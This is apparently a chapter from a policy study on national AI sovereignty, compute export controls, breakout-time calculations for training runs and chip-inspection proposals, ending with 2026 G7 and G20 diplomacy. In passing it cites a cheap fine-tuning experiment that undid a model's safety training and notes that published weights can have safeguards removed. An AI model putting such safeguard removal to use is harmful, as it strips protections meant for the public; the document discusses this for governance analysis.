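Those who think states must own the technology can argue that a supplier is least likely to keep a guarantee when it has a strong reason to break it, which is also when the guarantee matters most. After the June order, Woodward and Rogoyski report, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. A state that only runs other countries' models also has little to offer its best engineers. They move to where the leading models are made, and each departure makes it harder for the state to build a leading model later.

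But Woodward and Rogoyski find no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier models. A state that insists on owning the technology will in practice own a weaker model and run it on foreign chips, which the fallback also provides. The remaining disagreement is about whether to pay for a team that can train the next model. South Korea and Switzerland have shown that a middle-sized country can afford such a team if it does not try to match the leaders.

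Assured access with a fallback suits Britain, Canada and other rich allies that mainly fear being cut off and have some influence in Washington. It suits the Netherlands, which could retaliate, even better. Poorer states may gain most from cheap access. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a month of moderate use of a leading model cost about $18, or 17 per cent of monthly output per person in Ethiopia. But these states are the least able to enforce a guarantee, so they would be safer bargaining as a group and asking for chips, training and cash as well as accounts.

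The case for possession is strongest for states in open conflict with a producer. In January 2025, ChatGPT and its main American rivals, Gemini and Claude, were all unavailable in Iran, Russia, Belarus, Syria and North Korea. The United States is unlikely to guarantee access to these governments, and they would have little reason to believe it if it did. Possession also appeals to governments that value making technology for its own sake, as Indian officials say they do. A treaty that only kept Fable 5 running would not satisfy India, although India could accept one while its own developers learned.

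France is harder to classify because its politicians object both to the risk of being cut off and to dependence itself. Galileo suggests that France does not insist on sole ownership, since the satellite navigation system belongs to the EU and France has one vote among many in how the EU runs it.

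## Whether national AI capability undermines controls based on computing power

States that want their own AI developers need chips, which are also the part of AI that governments can most easily control. An enrichment plant gives its owner both reactor fuel and a shorter route to a bomb. Similarly, a large national computing site can serve hospitals and ministries or train a model that other governments fear.

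### Chips that governments can count

Controls on compute are possible because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of scarce chips. Belfield notes that the sites are large, visible and expensive, and that many of the steps in making the chips can be done by only one to three companies in the world. By comparison, each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers. A government could therefore record who buys the chips, find out where they are and send inspectors, which it cannot do with weights or code.

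Regulators often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, so they use the number of operations in training as a proxy for danger. European Union law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). A 2023 American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. China's October 2026 draft export controls also use 10^26.

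Computing power is an imperfect proxy for a model's capability. Kimi K3's training used at most about a fifth of 10^26 operations, yet the model once completed the American evaluators' simulated network attack. Altering a finished model takes hardly any computing power. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's customisation service to undo the safety training of one of its models with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Compute controls can limit who makes a powerful model, but they do little to prevent misuse of one that is already public.

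### The American rule of January 2025 and its replacement

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to apply compute controls to the whole world through its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including France and South Korea, could import advanced chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran, could expect a refusal. Every other country, including India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, had a national limit on chip imports, which data centres could exceed if they met American security conditions.

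The limit for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in American export law. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip when the rule came out, counts as about 15,800 units, so each country could have imported about 50,000 of them. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries that accepted the security conditions access to American models and large clusters of chips.

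Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, before most of the obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The rule legally remained in place until 19 November 2026, when a new regulation removed most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The new regulation mainly concerns data centres' customers. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. If a data centre will not give details of its customers, the supplier counts as knowing about a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced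 Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can also need American authorisation if their operator starts renting them to such companies.

The regulation added five countries to the about 40 that already needed licences for advanced chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It also dropped the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American policy towards China has been less strict than this suggests. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. Washington made these chips harder to rent in the same year.

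### An AI breakout time

The nuclear idea of breakout time can be applied to compute as the time a state would need to train a model above an agreed limit with the chips it already has. If the limit is C operations and each of N chips does r useful operations a second, the time is C / (N × r) seconds.

An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. Developers typically get about 40 per cent of that, or about 4 × 10^14. A cluster of 25,000 H100s therefore takes 10^26 / (25,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to reach 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 takes 29 days.

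Newer chips shorten the training time. The GB300, which the Commerce Department let G42 buy in 2025, can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, of which 10^15 are useful at the same 40 per cent rate. Better training methods shorten the time further. If the number of operations needed halves every eight months, the rate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, matching a two-year-old model that took 10^26 operations now takes 1.25 × 10^25.

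| Cluster | Days to reach 10^26 operations | Days to match a two-year-old 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 H100s | 116 | 14 |
| 100,000 H100s | 29 | 3.6 |
| 25,000 GB300s | 46 | 5.8 |
| 100,000 GB300s | 12 | 1.4 |
| 35,000 GB300s (G42's 2025 authorisation) | 33 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 GB300s (the size of South Korea's planned frontier programme) | 116 | 14 |

These figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it, the further training after it, hardware failures, or the years it takes to build a competent team. The chips must also all work as one cluster, but India's 45,000 chips are spread over 15 companies and do not. A newcomer would need far longer than the table shows, while an experienced developer might come fairly close to the times listed.

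The old American limit looks weak by this calculation. A country that had imported the full 50,000 H100s allowed and linked them together could have reached 10^26 operations in 58 days. The new threshold of 750 chips is much tighter, since a cluster of that size would need more than ten years to do the same.

The negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran wanted a breakout time of at least a year. A state with about 7,900 H100s, or 3,200 GB300s, would need a year to perform 10^26 operations. But the computing needed for a given model keeps falling, unlike the separative work needed for a bomb. After two years, the state's allowance would have to fall to about 400 GB300s to keep it a year away from a model of the same ability. South Korea already promises each of its competing teams more than twice as many chips as that, and few governments would sign an agreement that shrank their computing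 power every year.

A breakout in AI is also less clearly a breach than a nuclear one. A state has almost no civilian reason to enrich uranium to 90 per cent, but it may train a model with 10^26 operations because it wants better medical software, and no treaty forbids such training.

### What inspectors could verify

In 2024, Belfield proposed introducing inspection in stages. Every advanced chip would get a unique number in a registry, and auditors would track the chips from factory to data centre and check a random sample. The largest data centres would report how customers used them. Auditors could also send random chips a mathematical challenge, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared training run.

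An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check that governments enforced these rules and would also promote research and share benefits. Under a parallel treaty, only states that met its safeguards could import the latest chips. Belfield expected all this to take years or decades.

The challenge test shows only whether a chip is busy, so inspectors need not learn any secrets, an advantage it shares with nuclear safeguards. But it could not distinguish a forbidden training run from a chatbot answering questions from millions of people. Inspectors would need more intrusive evidence, such as records of what the chips computed. Gomes favours chips that can prove cryptographically what they are running, with limits on work that lacks such proof. He accepts that older chips would need separate arrangements and that the method raises questions about civil liberties.

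Monitoring would also have to be nearly continuous, since an annual inspection is of little use if a site can reach the limit in 12 days. Governments have so far gone no further than disclosure. Malaysia, for instance, plans to make data centres report their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

### More clusters and more ways to fail

Belfield thinks the regime is workable partly because only five to ten companies in the world matter. Each new national developer adds sites to inspect and another government that might stop co-operating. If each state with a frontier-sized cluster had an independent 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of breaking the rules in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 4 per cent with two such states and 33 per cent with twenty.

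More developers would also mean more copies of powerful model weights that could be stolen. The research organisation Rand grades the security of AI developers from one to five, and Belfield reported in 2024 that none had reached level three, at which a company could probably keep out criminal gangs. A national laboratory with a small budget is unlikely to do better than the American companies did then. If it publishes its weights, as the Swiss and Koreans do, anyone can download them and cheaply remove the safeguards.

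A state that left the regime would also keep its chips, which would last long enough for many runs above the limit.

These are good reasons to worry about very large clusters, but they don't apply to most national programmes, which are too small. Switzerland's supercomputer, Alps, has about 10,000 chips roughly as fast as an H100. It would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, running nothing else. The concern applies more to the planned European gigafactories and the Emirati campus.

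The biggest clusters are in the countries least likely to accept outside inspection. Gomes cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. All other countries share the remaining tenth, so even strict limits on every dependent state would address only a small part of the danger.

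### The risk of driving states away

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to models and chips can make AI less safe, because people who cannot get them through channels that regulators can audit will turn to smugglers, foreign providers and downloaded copies. He would rather let model weights circulate widely and put the safeguards in the chips.

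Gomes's evidence is mixed. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which shows that export controls did not end demand. But at $30,000 a chip, that is only about 5,300 chips, which would need about a year and a half to reach 10^26 operations. Gomes also cites R1, the open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and claimed rivalled the best American models despite the controls. But DeepSeek's founder said in 2026 that a shortage of computing power had left China two years behind. The controls seem to have slowed China without stopping it. He also uses a survey of companies whose employees use banned chatbots, which is weak evidence of how governments behave.

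The better argument for accommodation is that inspection needs consent. A government that has been refused chips has no reason to let inspectors count the ones it got elsewhere. If it is allowed a moderate cluster in return for accepting inspection, it has something to lose by cheating. Belfield's proposal relies on the same incentive, although he is much more concerned than Gomes to keep the largest training runs in few hands.

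### What Argentina, Brazil and Iran suggest

Argentina and Brazil built secret uranium enrichment plants after nuclear suppliers tightened their terms, then accepted mutual and international inspection without giving up enrichment. This supports the view that denying states a technology drives their programmes into secrecy, and that letting them keep the capability under inspection can bring those programmes back into the open.

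But suppliers had insisted on full safeguards, which was one reason the two governments agreed, so the case supports making chip supply conditional on inspection more than it supports supplying chips freely. Brazil's refusal of the Additional Protocol also shows a limit of inspection, because an AI regime that inspected only declared data centres would miss undeclared ones.

Iran is a harder case for both sides. After the United States cut off fuel for its research reactor, Iran turned to Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, which fits the argument about unmonitored suppliers. But Iran also hid its work from inspectors after it had accepted safeguards. Accommodation worked better under the 2015 agreement, until the United States left it and Iran used the skills and machines it had kept to enrich uranium to 60 per cent.

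An accommodation in AI could fail the same way, but faster. Iran took nearly three years to go that far, while a state with 100,000 modern chips and a trained team could exceed a compute limit within two weeks of leaving an agreement. Accommodation is therefore safest for clusters small enough to give inspectors months to react, which would include most of today's national programmes.

Argentina and Brazil also accepted inspections because they applied equally to both. If foreign inspectors counted chips in India while nobody inspected data centres in Texas, India could object to the regime as it did to the NPT.

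### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States has shown little interest in shared oversight of its AI developers. In September and October 2026, the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, asked the other G7 governments to set up a high-level group to test the most advanced models and exchange information about risks and incidents. UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the United States would not join a statement with the other six and asked them to wait for its own assessment. A White House official called the proposal vague and feared unnecessary bureaucracy.

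France still published a summary of the ministers' online meeting of 20 October, without the other governments' joint approval. The ministers had agreed at least to consider common methods of assessing AI risks, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. France planned to bring up the group again in December.

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron gathered a wider set of signatories for the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits them to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the American treasury secretary took part in the discussion, but that neither the United States nor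 China signed. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak, and it sets no shared limits on risk.

Britain takes over the presidency of the Group of 20 (G20) major economies from the United States in December 2026, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee about a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

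10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for the compact:

- People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks.
- AI should serve the public, and bad actors should not get hold of it.

British officials plan to proceed in two stages, according to a Politico article that enikos.gr relayed on 4 December. They would start with technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves, and leave any formal agreement on regulation until later, when they expect resistance from the United States, China or both. Detailed talks would probably begin only in 2027. The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, but Burnham told the committee that this would be too late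 to agree safeguards.

G20 technology ministers agreed on a set of principles in September 2026, but those aimed to speed up innovation, investment and growth, as IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reported. Moving to independent checks on American and Chinese developers would be a considerable change for the group.

The Paris Call and Burnham's four aims concern how developers test and report on their models. Neither would provide for counting chips, limiting training runs or inspecting data centres, so controls on compute still rest mainly on American export law. Burnham offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which could help a dependent state judge the models it buys, but he did not assure them that they could keep buying.

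Some of the governments calling for common safety rules are also trying to reduce their dependence on the biggest AI companies. Days before the American order of June 2026, Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to them (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Prime Minister Mark Carney then said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". By September his AI minister was also discussing a new AI safety organisation with foreign counterparts (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). If the Canadian plan produces large new computing clusters, that organisation would have to decide whether to inspect facilities belonging to its own founders.
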